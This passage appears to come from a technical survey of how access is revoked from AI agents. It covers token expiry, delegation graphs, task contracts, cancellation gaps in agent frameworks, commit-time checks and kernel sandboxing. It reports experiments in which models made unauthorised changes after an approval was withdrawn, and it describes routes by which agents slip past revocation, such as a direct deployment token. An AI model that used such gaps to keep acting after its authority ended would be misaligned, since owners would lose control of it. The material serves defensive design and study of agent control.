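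seL4, a small operating-system kernel built on capabilities, can delete the capabilities themselves. It keeps a tree that links each capability to the one it came from. Revoking a capability deletes everything below it in the tree and leaves the original with its owner. The kernel can find every copy because programs never hold the capabilities directly. No service can do this for a token that has crossed a network, since the token is a string of bits and copies could be anywhere.

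Expiry ends a grant without anyone having to send a message, so it is a useful fallback when other mechanisms fail. It works only if renewal stops too. Many agents hold a short-lived access token and a second token for obtaining new access tokens. An owner who cancels only the second token still has to wait for the current access token to expire.

An epoch is a version number that a service stores for a user, an agent or a task. Each token contains the number that was current when the issuer created it. If the service raises the stored number from 7 to 8, every token marked 7 fails, even if the service never kept a list of them. This is less precise than revoking one token, because raising a user's epoch also cuts off agents the user wanted to keep, and each of those then needs a new token.

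According to Subramanian and Sengupta, revoking access is extremely hard or even impossible if services check tokens entirely offline. They think an online check is worth the added delay in most cases.

The Shared Signals Framework, a standard from the OpenID Foundation, lets an issuer notify services of a revocation without waiting for them to ask. Services subscribe to a stream of signed events, including one that reports the end of a session. An MCP server could use the framework to report a misbehaving agent to the company's identity provider, which would then end the agent's session. However, each receiver decides how to respond. A service that ignores the event or never subscribed will keep accepting the token, so these notices work best with tokens that expire quickly.

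### How many calls still pass

Let $c$ be the number of calls an agent makes per second, and $\tau$ the time from revocation until the checks use the new record. The number of calls that can still pass is at most

$$N = c \times \tau.$$

For a token that services check locally, $\tau$ is its remaining life $L$. If a service checks online but stores each answer for $d$ seconds, $\tau$ is at most $d$. The results for an agent making two calls a second are:

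| Check | Calls that can still pass |
|---|---|
| Local, with five minutes left on the token | 2 × 300 = 600 |
| Online, with answers stored for ten seconds | 2 × 10 = 20 |
| Local, with five minutes and 50 uses left | 50 |
| Online for every call | None, except requests the service has already accepted |

These are worst cases. If the owner revokes the grant at a random moment in the life of a five-minute token, the token has two and a half minutes left on average, enough for 300 calls.

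Checking every call online would generate 120 queries a minute for this one agent, and storing answers for ten seconds reduces that to six. The service also needs a rule for when it can't reach the checker. If it refuses all calls, a failure of the checker stops every agent. If it accepts them, a revoked token can keep working until it expires, and anyone who can block the connection to the checker can delay a revocation.

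A cap on a token's uses only works if one count covers every copy of the token. If four services each counted separately toward a cap of 50, they would together allow 200 calls.

The number of calls is only a rough guide to the harm, since one merge can matter more than 600 reads. A repository could rely on a stored answer about whether the grant is still valid for reads, but make a fresh check before each merge. Most of the agent's calls would then add no traffic, and merges would stop sooner than reads after the grant is withdrawn.

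### Delegation can lengthen the delay

Suppose the owner revokes the release agent's access at 14:00, when its five-minute token still has its full life left. If services check tokens locally, the agent can issue its helper a new five-minute token just before 14:05. The helper can do the same for another agent just before 14:10, and that agent can keep working until 14:15. In general, if new tokens last for a time $T$ and the agents can delegate $k$ more times, access can continue after revocation for up to

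$$L + kT.$$

With two delegations that is 15 minutes, or 1,800 calls if one agent at a time makes two calls a second.

If each child token must expire no later than its parent, the $kT$ term disappears, and all three tokens expire by 14:05. Macaroons and AgentCap both have this property. Several helpers working at once can still multiply the number of calls, and ten of them could make 6,000 in those five minutes. The rule also doesn't help if the issuer renews the parent token after the owner has revoked the grant, so the issuer has to check for revocation at every renewal.

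Delays from stored answers can also add up. If a gateway keeps the issuer's answer for 10 seconds and a service behind it keeps the gateway's answer for another 10, the service may act on information that is 20 seconds old.

An online check can cover a whole chain of grants. In Subramanian and Sengupta's travel example, a booking service follows the chain behind a token and can refuse the booking if a grantor has lost its own access. The user can therefore stop all the booking agents by revoking the coordinator's grant. The coordinator also revokes grants routinely. It first gives the other agents tokens that only let them hold seats and rooms, and when the user approves the plan, it replaces these with tokens that let them spend stated amounts.

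### A helper with two grants

Revoking everything below a grant works when each agent has only one grantor. But suppose a developer's release agent and a technical writer's documentation agent have both allowed the same helper to read the release notes. If the developer withdraws the release agent's grant, the helper should still be able to work for the writer. Cutting off the helper and every agent below it would also stop the writer's work.

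Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat each delegation as an arrow in a graph and let an owner revoke a single arrow. Let $\text{reach}(G)$ be the set of agents that some chain of grants connects to an original grantor. Revoking arrow $e$ should cut off exactly

$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus \{e\}),$$

which is the set of agents that had a chain before and have none without $e$. A program can find them by following the arrows twice, once with $e$ and once without it, much as for the inventory of the release agent's resources. The helper is in both results, so it keeps its access to the release notes. The program has to repeat the calculation for each permission. If only the release agent had let the helper read test logs, that access should end.

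A security team that withdraws several grants at once has to account for all of them when it works out who loses access. If it withdraws both of the helper's grants but tests each one against the original graph, the other grant is still in place in each test, so the helper keeps its access. Liu and colleagues simulated 39,991 sets of two to four withdrawals, and in about 21% of them this mistake left at least one agent with access it should have lost. The team can avoid the mistake by removing all the withdrawn arrows before calculating, or by updating the graph after each withdrawal.

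A revocation can also miss agents at other companies. If the helper passes its access to an agent at a second company, the first company's records may not include that agent, so a revocation based on those records will miss it. In VERA, the delegating company signs each grant, and the receiving company signs a list of all the grants its agent has accepted. Whoever revokes a grant can then send out a list of the agents that lose access and an intact chain of grants for every agent that keeps it. A service can check this evidence without asking a central server. If someone leaves out a surviving grant to make an agent look disconnected, the signed lists reveal the omission.

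In their main test, Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each in LangGraph, a framework for building agents, and recorded 2,000 delegations. In 320 of the withdrawals they tested, the agent had another valid grant. VERA preserved the agent's access in all 320, while revoking the whole tree always removed it. Across 1,960 withdrawals, revoking the whole tree gave the right answer 35.7% of the time. Following only one company's records gave the right answer 49.0% of the time, and it failed in all 880 cases where the loss of access should have crossed a company boundary.

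These scores mainly confirm that the program follows its own definition, which already implies that a tree method will cut off shared agents. Since each combination ran 20 times, the 320 cases probably amount to about 16 distinct ones. How often real agents share helpers matters more, but the evidence is indirect. Among 47 workflow graphs from public LangGraph applications, 31 had a component with more than one parent. Those graphs show which step can lead to which, but a shared step doesn't necessarily hold two separate grants.

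Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. For 2,000 agents, working out who loses access took about 2 milliseconds, and verifying the evidence took about half a second. A service does this once per revocation.

VERA treats any one valid grant as enough for access. If a policy requires two people to approve an agent, withdrawing either approval should end its access, which requires a different calculation. VERA also relies on other software to deliver notices. To account for the delivery delay, Liu and colleagues suggest allowing for $v(\text{TTL} + \delta)$ further operations, where $v$ is the agent's rate of operations, TTL is how long a service may rely on stored information and $\delta$ is the delay. In the earlier example, a three-second delay would raise the number of remaining calls from 20 to 26.

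An agent may be using a grant when someone withdraws it. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) proposes recording which sets of grants could authorize each running agent and which set it is using. If someone withdraws a grant in the set it is using, the agent can continue only after the system switches it, in a single step, to a set without that grant.

The right answer can also depend on the order of the grants. Suppose the release agent authorises the helper, the helper authorises a log reader, and the documentation agent then authorises the helper too. When the release agent's grant ends, VERA keeps the log reader, because a chain now runs through the documentation agent. Griffiths and Wade (1976), who designed access control for IBM's experimental database System R, would have removed it, because their rule was to restore the state that would have existed without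 the withdrawn grant. Without that grant, the helper would have had no access to pass on when it authorised the log reader. In *ResidualAuth* (2026), a formal model of revocable delegation, each grant likewise has one selected parent and remains effective only while its chain of parents leads back to a grant from the owner. A system that follows either rule has to keep a history of grants as well as the current graph.

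### Ending access when a subtask ends

Most temporary access should end when the work that needed it is finished. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that removes such access while a coding agent continues with the rest of its task.

PORTICO enforces a task contract that somebody writes in advance. In its running example, an agent has to add a timeout setting to one file and carry the change into a second. In simplified notation, the contract is:

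```
at the start:  read and write src/api.py and tests/test_api.py
               run the API test
on request:    read and write src/serialization.py
               read tests/test_serialization.py
               until tests pass, the subtask ends or the phase ends
never:         read notes/packaging.md
               write requirements.txt
               contact any network host
```

1. The agent starts with handles for the API file and its test. A handle is an opaque identifier that gives access to one resource for one kind of effect.
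2. The agent tries to read the packaging notes, and PORTICO refuses.
3. It requests the serialization file. The request matches a rule in the contract, so PORTICO creates handles for the file and ties them to an epoch. They become available at the agent's next step.
4. The agent reads and edits the file through these handles.
5. The tests pass. Before the agent's next request, PORTICO closes the grant and removes the handles from the options the agent sees.
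6. The agent presents an old handle. PORTICO finds that its epoch has closed and refuses the call.

PORTICO closes or extends a grant based on events from outside the model, such as a test PORTICO launched itself, a signal from the workflow software or a decision by an authenticated person. The model can't close or extend a grant by writing that a subtask is complete. Reopening a closed grant requires a new outside event. Closing a grant doesn't remove a file's contents from the model's input, so the agent can still use what it has read.

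To isolate the effect of revocation, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that issued the same grants at the same turns but never closed them. Both used the model Qwen3-Coder 30B.

| | PORTICO | Same grants, never closed |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Runs that stayed within scope | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Later reuses allowed | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The 10-to-0 difference is not very striking, because a system that never closes grants will always accept an old handle, and PORTICO's check is ordinary code that gives the same answer each time. Santos-Grueiro treats repeated runs of an episode as a test of reproducibility, so the ten runs are not independent trials. Even ten independent successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%.

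In the cases tested for the comparison, the mechanism worked and closing grants didn't reduce the number of completed tasks. The test was built around attempts to reuse old access, so it can't show how often an agent would make such attempts in ordinary work.

Further tests extended the result from reading to more harmful actions, namely writing files, changing version-control data and sending data over a network. In each of six cases, the model used a temporary handle properly and then received a malicious instruction to use it again after it had been closed. PORTICO blocked the reuse in all six cases, while the version that kept its grants allowed it in all six.

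Closing grants can prevent an agent from finishing its work. In 42 combinations of contract and model on real repositories, PORTICO completed 31 tasks, while a version that kept its grants completed all 42. The difference arose when a contract closed a grant too early or provided no way to reopen it, or when the model didn't request access again. In a separate set of 37 controlled coding episodes, each run five times, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, while an agent with a fixed list of permitted tools completed 180. When limited to its initial access, PORTICO completed 21%.

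Santos-Grueiro also ran 14 tasks on real Python projects under six systems, one of which had full access. Every system completed every task without a forbidden effect. The contracts can therefore work on real code, but the result is no evidence that they prevented violations, since none occurred even with full access.

It is less clear whether hiding closed options helps more than just refusing them. A version that showed the agent more options under the same rules also had no forbidden effects. It produced more refused proposals than PORTICO in one group of tests (84 against 67) and fewer in another (39 against 48).

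PORTICO's guarantee covers only calls that pass through the monitor, so it would not cover an unmonitored shell. The test system also handled requests one at a time. A system that runs calls in parallel has to check each handle again immediately before the call takes effect.

### Access that outlasts the work

Few companies seem to end access this promptly. Delinea (2026), which sells identity security software, surveyed employees as well as IT and security leaders about AI tools and agents at work. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* reports that 42% of the leaders said their organisations had no automatic way to remove AI access when a session ended. Some organisations revoked permissions on a schedule or left credentials active until an audit, and others relied on employees to disconnect the tools.

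The survey comes from a vendor whose products address this problem, and it relies on respondents' accounts of their own employers. The 42% figure suggests that leftover access is common, but it isn't a precise estimate. In an earlier survey of over 2,000 IT decision-makers, published in March 2026, Delinea found that 59% of organisations lacked a workable alternative to permanent privileged access for software accounts and AI agents.

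Revoking access quickly can make almost no difference if detection is slow. Respondents to the later survey often said their organisations had taken a day or longer to detect the most recent case of an AI tool or agent going beyond its intended scope. An agent making two calls a second would make 172,800 calls if it went undetected for a day. Removing access automatically at the end of a session limits this because it doesn't depend on anyone noticing a problem.

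Several products let an operator cut off access quickly, but they differ in what they cover. At Buildkite, which runs software builds and tests, an administrator can revoke existing OAuth access in one action if it has a refresh token (used to obtain new access tokens). This includes connections through remote MCP. Buildkite's *Revoke OAuth access for your organization* lists what keeps working, including OAuth tokens issued without a refresh token, personal API tokens, browser sessions and any authorisation granted after the administrator confirms. An agent that holds both an OAuth token and a developer's personal token would therefore keep some of its access.

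Other services revoke by client or by type of credential. *Revoke or delete an OAuth client or connection*, from the software company Elastic, explains that revoking an MCP client ends all of its connections and that its existing tokens fail the next time they are validated. GitHub's *Credential revocation and deauthorization by token type* (2026) describes how an administrator can revoke every credential of one type, such as all of a user's personal access tokens, and leave the user's SSH keys in place. This avoids unnecessary disruption if the administrator has identified the right type, but an agent that also holds another type of credential can keep using it.

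Products sold as kill switches for agents have similar gaps. According to a support page from Okta, which manages company logins, an administrator uses its switch by manually disabling the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server. The agent then can't get new tokens, but its existing tokens work until they expire unless an administrator revokes them separately. Okta's Universal Logout function can deactivate all of an agent's access tokens, according to Techzine's *Okta launches platform to secure AI agents*. A planned version of the switch will revoke active tokens and end sessions when an administrator deactivates the agent, according to SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance*.

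Salesforce's MuleSoft offers an Agent Kill Switch that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a whole company account. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* quotes the company as claiming that the order to stop holds even if the agent tries to evade it. But according to MuleSoft's *Detect and Contain Rogue Agents*, the feature works only on gateways that customers run themselves, and administrators have to apply its policy to each model proxy they want to protect. An agent that can reach a model or service another way could presumably keep using it.

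An operator can check how complete a cut-off is by applying it to a test agent that holds one credential of each kind, then attempting a harmless call with each. For the release agent, these credentials would include its repository token, its chat login and the deployment token on the test machine. The operator should also check whether the agent is still running. Some organisations in Delinea's survey could revoke credentials immediately but needed more time to end the agent's session, and the agent may be able to keep working until the session ends.

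## Stopping work that has already begun

Revoking all the release agent's credentials stops it from making new requests, but may not affect a request that another system has already accepted. Suppose the owner has let the agent deploy releases through a service that queues requests until a worker program is free to carry them out. At 14:00 the agent requests deployment of version 3.2, and a minute later the owner finds a serious fault in that version. Whether the owner can still stop the deployment depends on how far it has progressed.

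### One deployment in four states

The request is *proposed* when the model has written the call but the harness hasn't sent it. It is *accepted* once the deployment service has queued it. It is *executing* while a worker copies the new files to the production servers, and *committed* when the worker switches customers to the new files.

*Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) defines the commit point as the moment after which a tool can't take back an effect by itself, such as when it hands an email over for delivery.

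| State | Revoke the agent's credential | Cancel the task | Kill the agent's process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The service refuses the request when it arrives | The harness drops the call | The call disappears, unless the harness saved it and resumes later |
| Accepted | No effect, unless the worker checks the grant again before starting | Removes the job, if the queue allows this and no worker has taken it | No effect, because the job is on another machine |
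| Executing | Blocks only steps that present the credential again | Stops the worker when it next checks for a cancellation, if it ever does | No effect on the worker |
| Committed | Prevents only further deployments | No effect | No effect |

Killing the worker could stop a running deployment. But it may leave the servers with only half of the new files, and many queues reassign a dead worker's job to another worker.

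Protocols for agents can't guarantee much more than this. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Zhu and Wang, describes cancellation of an MCP task as a change to the task's recorded state that takes effect eventually. A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, specifies only an attempt to cancel. Zhu and Wang consider this design necessary because remote work may already be past the point where it can be stopped. An acknowledged cancellation therefore doesn't prove that the work has stopped.

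The owner may not know which state a request is in. As Zhou and Zhang point out, a failed acknowledgement can leave the sender unsure whether a message was delivered. If the deployment service's reply is lost, the agent can't tell whether the deployment never started or has finished, and trying again might deploy twice.

### Effects that nobody can recall

After the commit point, the owner can only make a further change. Redeploying version 3.1, for example, restores the old code but does not reverse any charges version 3.2 has made to customers or recall any email it has sent them.

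Reading is also irreversible. Once the release agent has read a customer list, revoking its access doesn't remove the copy in the model's input. Other copies may be in the harness's log, at the company that hosts the model, and in a message to the helper agent. The owner can delete the copies they know about but can't show that no others exist. They can replace a leaked token, but not leaked personal data such as a customer's medical history.

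Messages have the same problem. A chat service may let a sender delete a message, but deleting it doesn't change what a colleague remembers or undo a merge that the bot has already made. For reads and messages, the last useful check comes before the service releases the information.

### Cancellation and timeouts in six frameworks

Most developers use a framework instead of writing their own harness. A framework is a software library that runs the agent's loop and provides commands to cancel a run or set a deadline for it. Khan tested whether six open-source frameworks stop an agent's effects when somebody uses these commands.

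The tests didn't involve a model. Each was the smallest workflow that could show the problem, with plain functions in place of an agent's decisions. The tool's only effect was to add a line to a log, so the log showed exactly when and how often the effect happened. This makes the results repeatable, and Khan got the same ones in at least three separate environments. Before running each test, Khan fixed the condition that would count as a failure:

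- **Cancellation:** the caller observes that the run has been cancelled, and the tool's effect happens afterwards.
- **Timeout:** the caller receives a report that the deadline has passed, and the effect happens afterwards.
- **Resuming:** a step performs an effect and then pauses for approval, and the effect happens again when the run resumes.

| Framework | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a reported timeout | Effect repeated on resuming |
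|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes, on a worker thread | No | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes | No |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes, on a worker thread | No | No |
| CrewAI | Yes | No, but see below | Not tested |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether cancelling a tool call stops the tool depends on how the tool runs. An asynchronous Python function gives up control whenever it waits for something, and the framework can stop it there. Cancelling worked in the three frameworks where Khan tested such functions. A function that blocks while it waits has to run on a separate worker thread, and in that case the framework stopped waiting for the function but left it running. In JavaScript, even asynchronous tools kept running, because the language cannot interrupt a promise, its object for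 an unfinished operation. A developer could therefore break cancellation by rewriting a tool in a way that looks harmless.

The frameworks also handle deadlines differently. LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no built-in timeout in the versions tested, so Khan applied a deadline from the surrounding program. OpenAI's SDK rejects a timeout on a synchronous tool, so the developer at least learns of the problem in advance. CrewAI passes the strict test only because it keeps the caller waiting past the deadline and reports the timeout after the tool has finished and its effect has happened.

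Khan also found that, in all five frameworks able to pause for approval before an action, the pause didn't reliably hold back other actions in the same run.

Moving to a sturdier workflow engine solves only part of the problem. Khan ran the same tests on Temporal, which records each completed step so that it can recover from crashes. Temporal didn't repeat effects when it resumed. A tool that regularly reported back to Temporal received the cancellation and stopped, but one that never reported back still completed its effect after the cancellation was reported to the caller. Effects also happened after timeouts. Temporal's documentation describes this behaviour.

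Khan searched the frameworks' public issue trackers to see whether users run into such failures, and found 13 direct reports. Six concern repeated work after resuming, five concern several approvals pending at once, and two concern cancellation. In the cancellation reports, part of a LangGraph workflow didn't stop when cancelled, and a LlamaIndex handler ran to completion after its run had been cancelled or had timed out. Khan treats the 13 as a minimum and not as a rate, because most come from the project with the largest tracker and an operator may never learn that an effect occurred late.

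### A gate outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that a tool has to consult before it performs an effect. The tool sends an identifier for the run, a key that names the effect (such as "deploy version 3.2") and whether the effect needs approval. SoundGate then goes through these steps:

1. If somebody has cancelled the run, it refuses.
2. If it has already released this effect for this run, it refuses the duplicate.
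3. If a person has rejected the effect, it refuses.
4. If the effect needs approval, it holds the effect until somebody decides.
5. Otherwise it releases the effect, and only then does the tool act.

The first step is to fence off cancelled runs. A worker thread that survives a cancellation can keep computing, but SoundGate blocks it from performing its effect. In scripted tests on all six frameworks, this stopped the late effects that had followed cancellations and timeouts. When Khan killed the gate partway through a test and restarted it, it still had its records of which runs had been cancelled and which effects had been released.

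Khan measured how SoundGate affected customer-service tasks from τ-bench, an independent benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. The gate added a median of 1.1 milliseconds to each write, in tasks that lasted 30 to 40 seconds. If it saves each decision to disk before answering, the median rises to roughly 7 to 11 milliseconds. Either delay is easily acceptable for a merge or a payment. SoundGate released all 20 writes in the test, so it didn't block legitimate work. Scores differed on eight tasks, which Khan attributes to variation in the models. With only 20 tasks run with the gate and 20 without, the test can't rule out a modest effect on success.

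Duplicate detection depends on how the keys are built. If the harness builds the key from the tool's arguments, a repeat of the same call gets the same key and SoundGate refuses it. But if the agent plans again after a lost reply, the arguments and therefore the key may change, and SoundGate treats the second attempt as a new effect. A key based on the purpose of the call, such as one deployment per release, would catch more of these repeats, but someone would have to define it for each tool.

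Some actions have more than one commit point. A card payment may first reserve the money and then collect it. SoundGate can check both steps, but if the owner cancels between them, the reservation remains and somebody has to release it. Cancelling a deployment after it changes a database but before it switches customers over could leave version 3.1 running on a database altered for version 3.2.

SoundGate also cannot apply a cancellation that arrives just after it releases an effect, while the tool's request is travelling to the service. It does not detect approvals withdrawn in other systems either. If a manager withdraws approval for a release in the company's approval system, and no program passes this on to SoundGate, the deployment goes ahead.

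### Checking authority at the commit point

In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) moves the authorization check into the service that makes the effect durable, and calls this commit-time authorization. Suppose the manager withdraws the approval for version 3.2 after the agent has read the approval and prepared the deployment. The files and the target server haven't changed, so a service that checks only those will still deploy it.

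At the moment of commit, the service needs evidence that:

- a live grant covers this exact effect;
- the facts on which the approval depended are still true;
- any earlier steps it depends on have finished;
- the request matches the approved target, operation and content;
- nobody has cancelled or replaced this branch of the work.

One approval has to satisfy the whole list. In an example from the paper, someone gives approval 3 for a change to a support ticket at version 7. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for that version and later revokes it. A careless program could combine the live grant from approval 3 with the current version number from approval 4. Both pieces of evidence are authentic and up to date, yet no live approval covers a change to version 8. Writing $J$ for an approval with its evidence and $s$ for a requirement, the service has to check

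$$\exists J\ \forall s:\ J \text{ satisfies } s,$$

whereas the careless program checks only $\forall s\ \exists J:\ J \text{ satisfies } s$. If two complete approvals exist and someone withdraws one, the other is still enough.

The system also has to check the approval and make the write in a single indivisible step, such as one database transaction. Otherwise someone can withdraw the approval after the check but before the write. Santos-Grueiro tested this with 300 requests to a ticket service whose approvals came from a separate service. When the client rechecked the approval just before writing, it caught approvals that had already been withdrawn, but if an approval was withdrawn after the recheck, the write always went through.

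With two separate services, one transaction usually can't cover both. The approval service therefore issues a reservation, which permits one exact effect, once, for a short time. The ticket service uses up the reservation in the same step as the write. This stopped the unauthorised writes in the test, though in each case the withdrawal came before the approval service issued a reservation. A reservation already issued works until it expires, even if someone withdraws the approval behind it. If it lasts $\tau$ seconds and each service's clock is within $\epsilon$ of the true time, the write can happen up to

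$$\tau + 2\epsilon$$

after issue. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to a millisecond, that is 10.002 seconds.

A shorter reservation reduces this delay but may expire before the agent's software can use it. When sixteen workers shared one client process, almost none used a 100-millisecond reservation in time. Giving each worker its own process raised the share to about 95% when the workers wrote to different targets.

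CommitGate, the program Santos-Grueiro built to choose a complete approval, added less than a millisecond on average compared with a simpler program that performed the same checks, on a path that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. The delay would increase more for a service that currently checks nothing.

### How agents respond to a withdrawn approval

Santos-Grueiro tested whether models stop when their permission lapses partway through a task. Five models were given 18 tasks in which the prompt permitted a change only while the approval and its conditions still held. After the agent had begun, the owner withdrew the approval or altered one of those conditions. Depending on the run, the agent received no signal, a notice, or a tool for checking the current status. The table shows how many of the runs without a protected service ended in an unauthorised change.

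| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 of 36 | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 of 36 | 0 of 36 | 22 of 36 |

(Fable's totals are smaller because its provider refused some requests.)

The results in the first column are partly due to the design, because an agent had no way to discover some of the changes. But its ordinary reading tools could reveal 14 of the 36, and GPT still made unauthorised changes after 8 of those 14 and Gemma after 13. A notice worked very well for the three strongest models. Qwen often sent its write together with the preparation step, before any notice could arrive. The status tool helped only if the model used it, which GPT did in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12.

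A second test was closer to the release agent's job. Agents fixed real bugs in a Python library, ran the tests and published the result, while the owner silently revoked permission to publish to production. GPT, Fable and Sonnet made 12 attempts to publish to production after the revocation through a service that checked only the state of the code repository, and all 12 succeeded. None succeeded in 12 runs with a service that also checked the permission. In 11 of those runs, the agent then published to a staging area for which it had separate permission, as instructed. All the code passed its tests, so a benchmark that tested only the code would have counted the unauthorised releases as successes.

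In LangChain, another agent framework, the model sees the state of the ticket when it requests a write. The framework then waits for approval and executes the write without letting the model check the ticket again, so even a perfectly attentive model could not have caught a change made during the wait. All 28 writes whose conditions had changed in that time went through, while the protected version refused all 28.

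The zeros for protected services are expected, because the services and the scoring program applied the same policy. They show that the check works as designed, but a company could still leave an important condition out of its policy.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories about faults, all now fixed, in three agent products to show that the problem exists outside the laboratory. In 12 of them, the product did something beyond what the user had approved, although nothing had changed between the approval and the action. In the other five, an approval remained in effect after something it depended on had changed, such as the contents of a script. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern one product, so the collection can't show how common such faults are.

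### When a withdrawn grant has stopped having effects

Commit-time authorization covers one effect at one service, but an agent's work may be spread over several services. An owner who has withdrawn a grant will want to know whether anything can still happen under it. Zhu and Wang use the term "root-scoped quiescence" for the state in which no new effect can depend on the original grant (the root).

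Their counterexample shows why the obvious signs that work has stopped aren't enough. Two users share one remote worker. Work for user A has put a message in a queue and made a reservation at an outside provider. A's controller then cancels the task, revokes the starting token and sees the local process exit. Even so, the worker can still pick up the message and finalize the reservation. Shutting down the worker would prevent this, but would also stop its work for user B. Leaving it running under B's permission could let A's old work continue.

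Suppose A is the release agent's owner and B is a technical writer who publishes documentation through the same worker. Zhu and Wang's procedure would run as follows:

1. **Retire the grant.** The system that issued the owner's grant raises its epoch from 7 to 8, so nobody can issue or extend access under epoch 7. In the same step it fixes the list of services to check and the list of messages already sent under epoch 7.
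2. **Fence each service.** The queue and the deployment service each record that epoch 7 has ended and refuse any new effect that depends on it. These fences go up at different times. If the deployment service accepts a request after step 1 but before its own fence, it has to issue a receipt proving that order.
3. **Account for messages.** Every message has a unique identifier, one record of being sent and one final record. The final record shows that a service accepted the message, that a fence refused it or that it expired.
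4. **Keep independent work.** If the writer's grant is enough by itself, the worker switches to it after a fresh authorization check and continues publishing documentation.
5. **Combine the reports.** Each service signs a report, and a separate program checks that the reports are complete and agree with each other.

Step 3 is necessary because each service can truthfully report that it has nothing waiting while a message is travelling between them. The queue might report that it is empty just before it sends its last message, and the deployment service might do so just before that message arrives. If $S$ is the collection of messages sent, and $A$, $F$ and $E$ are those accepted, refused by a fence and expired, the program checks that

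$$S = A \uplus F \uplus E,$$

where $\uplus$ combines collections without merging duplicates. A lost or duplicated message breaks the equality. The system also has to follow any accepted message to its end, because accepting it may have started new work.

The result is one of three verdicts. If the fence rejected the queued deployment and everything else is accounted for, the owner's grant is *quiescent*. If the worker still holds a usable reservation, it is *not quiescent*. If the deployment service hasn't responded, the verdict is *indeterminate*, no matter how long the owner waits.

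A verdict of quiescent tells the owner only that the old grant can't cause anything new. A deployment accepted before the fence may still be finishing, the worker may be busy with the writer's documentation, and nothing has been undone.

### Tests without real services

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure with a suite that used no outside providers, and all 17 outcomes matched those they had registered. Two runs that only cancelled the task and one that only retired the grant accepted an effect that had already been scheduled. Two runs with fences, one with a restart and one with an outdated process refused it. This supports their central claim that neither cancelling the task nor retiring the grant is enough without a fence at the service.

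A separately written checker accepted the records of all 17 outcomes. It also rejected 44 altered records whose digital fingerprints had been recomputed to match the alterations, so it checked each record's meaning as well as whether someone had tampered with it.

The program follows its design in seventeen cases that the designers wrote. These tests involved no real providers, so they don't show whether a cloud service could list all its pending operations, install a fence quickly or produce the necessary receipts. They also don't show how often a company would get a useful verdict. If a company uses ten services and one can't supply evidence, every task that may have used that service ends as indeterminate.

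### Routes around the check and services that can't report

SoundGate, commit-time authorization and root-scoped quiescence all depend on complete mediation. SoundGate's fence does not stop a tool that acts without going through SoundGate. The commit-time check does not cover effects that bypass the protected service, and a quiescent verdict could be false if a service is missing from Zhu and Wang's list.

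The release agent has such a route, because the deployment token on its test machine gives direct access to production storage. Fencing the deployment service's queue would leave this route open. The storage service is a better place for the final check, because both routes end there. It would have to check the grant behind each write, not only the token.

Outside services are harder to handle because the owner can't change them. Suppose the agent has asked an outside mailing company to announce version 3.2 the next morning. If the company lets the owner look up scheduled announcements, the owner can see that this one is pending. If it lets the owner block everything sent under the old grant, the owner can stop the announcement. A guaranteed expiry would set a time after which it could no longer go out. If the company offers none of these and sends no final receipt, the owner can't tell whether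 the announcement is about to go out or never will. Zhu and Wang conclude that such a service can never contribute to a quiescent verdict.

The owner can keep delayed work in a system they control. If their own queue holds the announcement until morning and checks that the grant is still valid just before passing it on, they can cancel it at any time overnight. Once the mailing company has the announcement, the owner should treat it as sent.

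## Enforcement by operating systems, virtual machines and network proxies

The harness can't check what a shell command does after it starts. It also can't check what a tool server does between receiving a request and replying, because it handles only the request and the reply.

Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent goes straight from a natural-language prompt to a tool call, so a policy on tool calls alone can leave gaps. They recommend deterministic checks at several layers, including the hardware, the operating system and the network.

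The harness still needs its own policy checks when these lower layers are in place. An operating system can block every attempt to open the token file, but it can't distinguish a merge command from an ordinary chat message, because both leave the machine as encrypted bytes on the same connection.

### Limits inside one kernel

The kernel is the core of an operating system. A program has to request access to a file or a network connection from the kernel through a system call, so the kernel is a good place to check such requests.

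Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, restricts a program's access to files. Each rule names a file or directory and the operations allowed there. Newer versions can also restrict network ports. Seccomp, another Linux mechanism, filters system calls. A seccomp filter can examine a call's number and simple arguments, but it can't look up the file path that an argument points to. It can therefore block all network connections but can't permit one directory and forbid another. Documentation hosted by Mintlify describes Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as combining Landlock rules for files with a seccomp filter that blocks network calls. On macOS, a single mechanism, Seatbelt, restricts both file and network access.

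With all three, a process gives up access and can't get it back, and any program it starts inherits the limits. To confine a command, the harness starts a small launcher, which restricts itself and then replaces itself with the command.

The owner can't use Landlock or seccomp to restrict a running process from outside, and files that a process opened before it was restricted stay open. To revoke a running test's access to a directory, the owner has to stop the test and restart it under new rules.

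Capsicum, which researchers presented in 2010 and which has been part of the FreeBSD operating system since version 9.0, turns Unix into something closer to a capability system. It treats file descriptors, the small numbers by which a Unix program refers to its open files, as capabilities:

1. A launcher opens the directory for the working branch and gets a descriptor for it.
2. It removes the operations the program won't need, such as deleting files. A program can reduce a descriptor's rights but can't add to them.
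3. The process enters capability mode, which it can't leave. It loses the access that came from its user's account and keeps only its descriptors.
4. If it needs another file later, a program outside can open that file and send it the descriptor.

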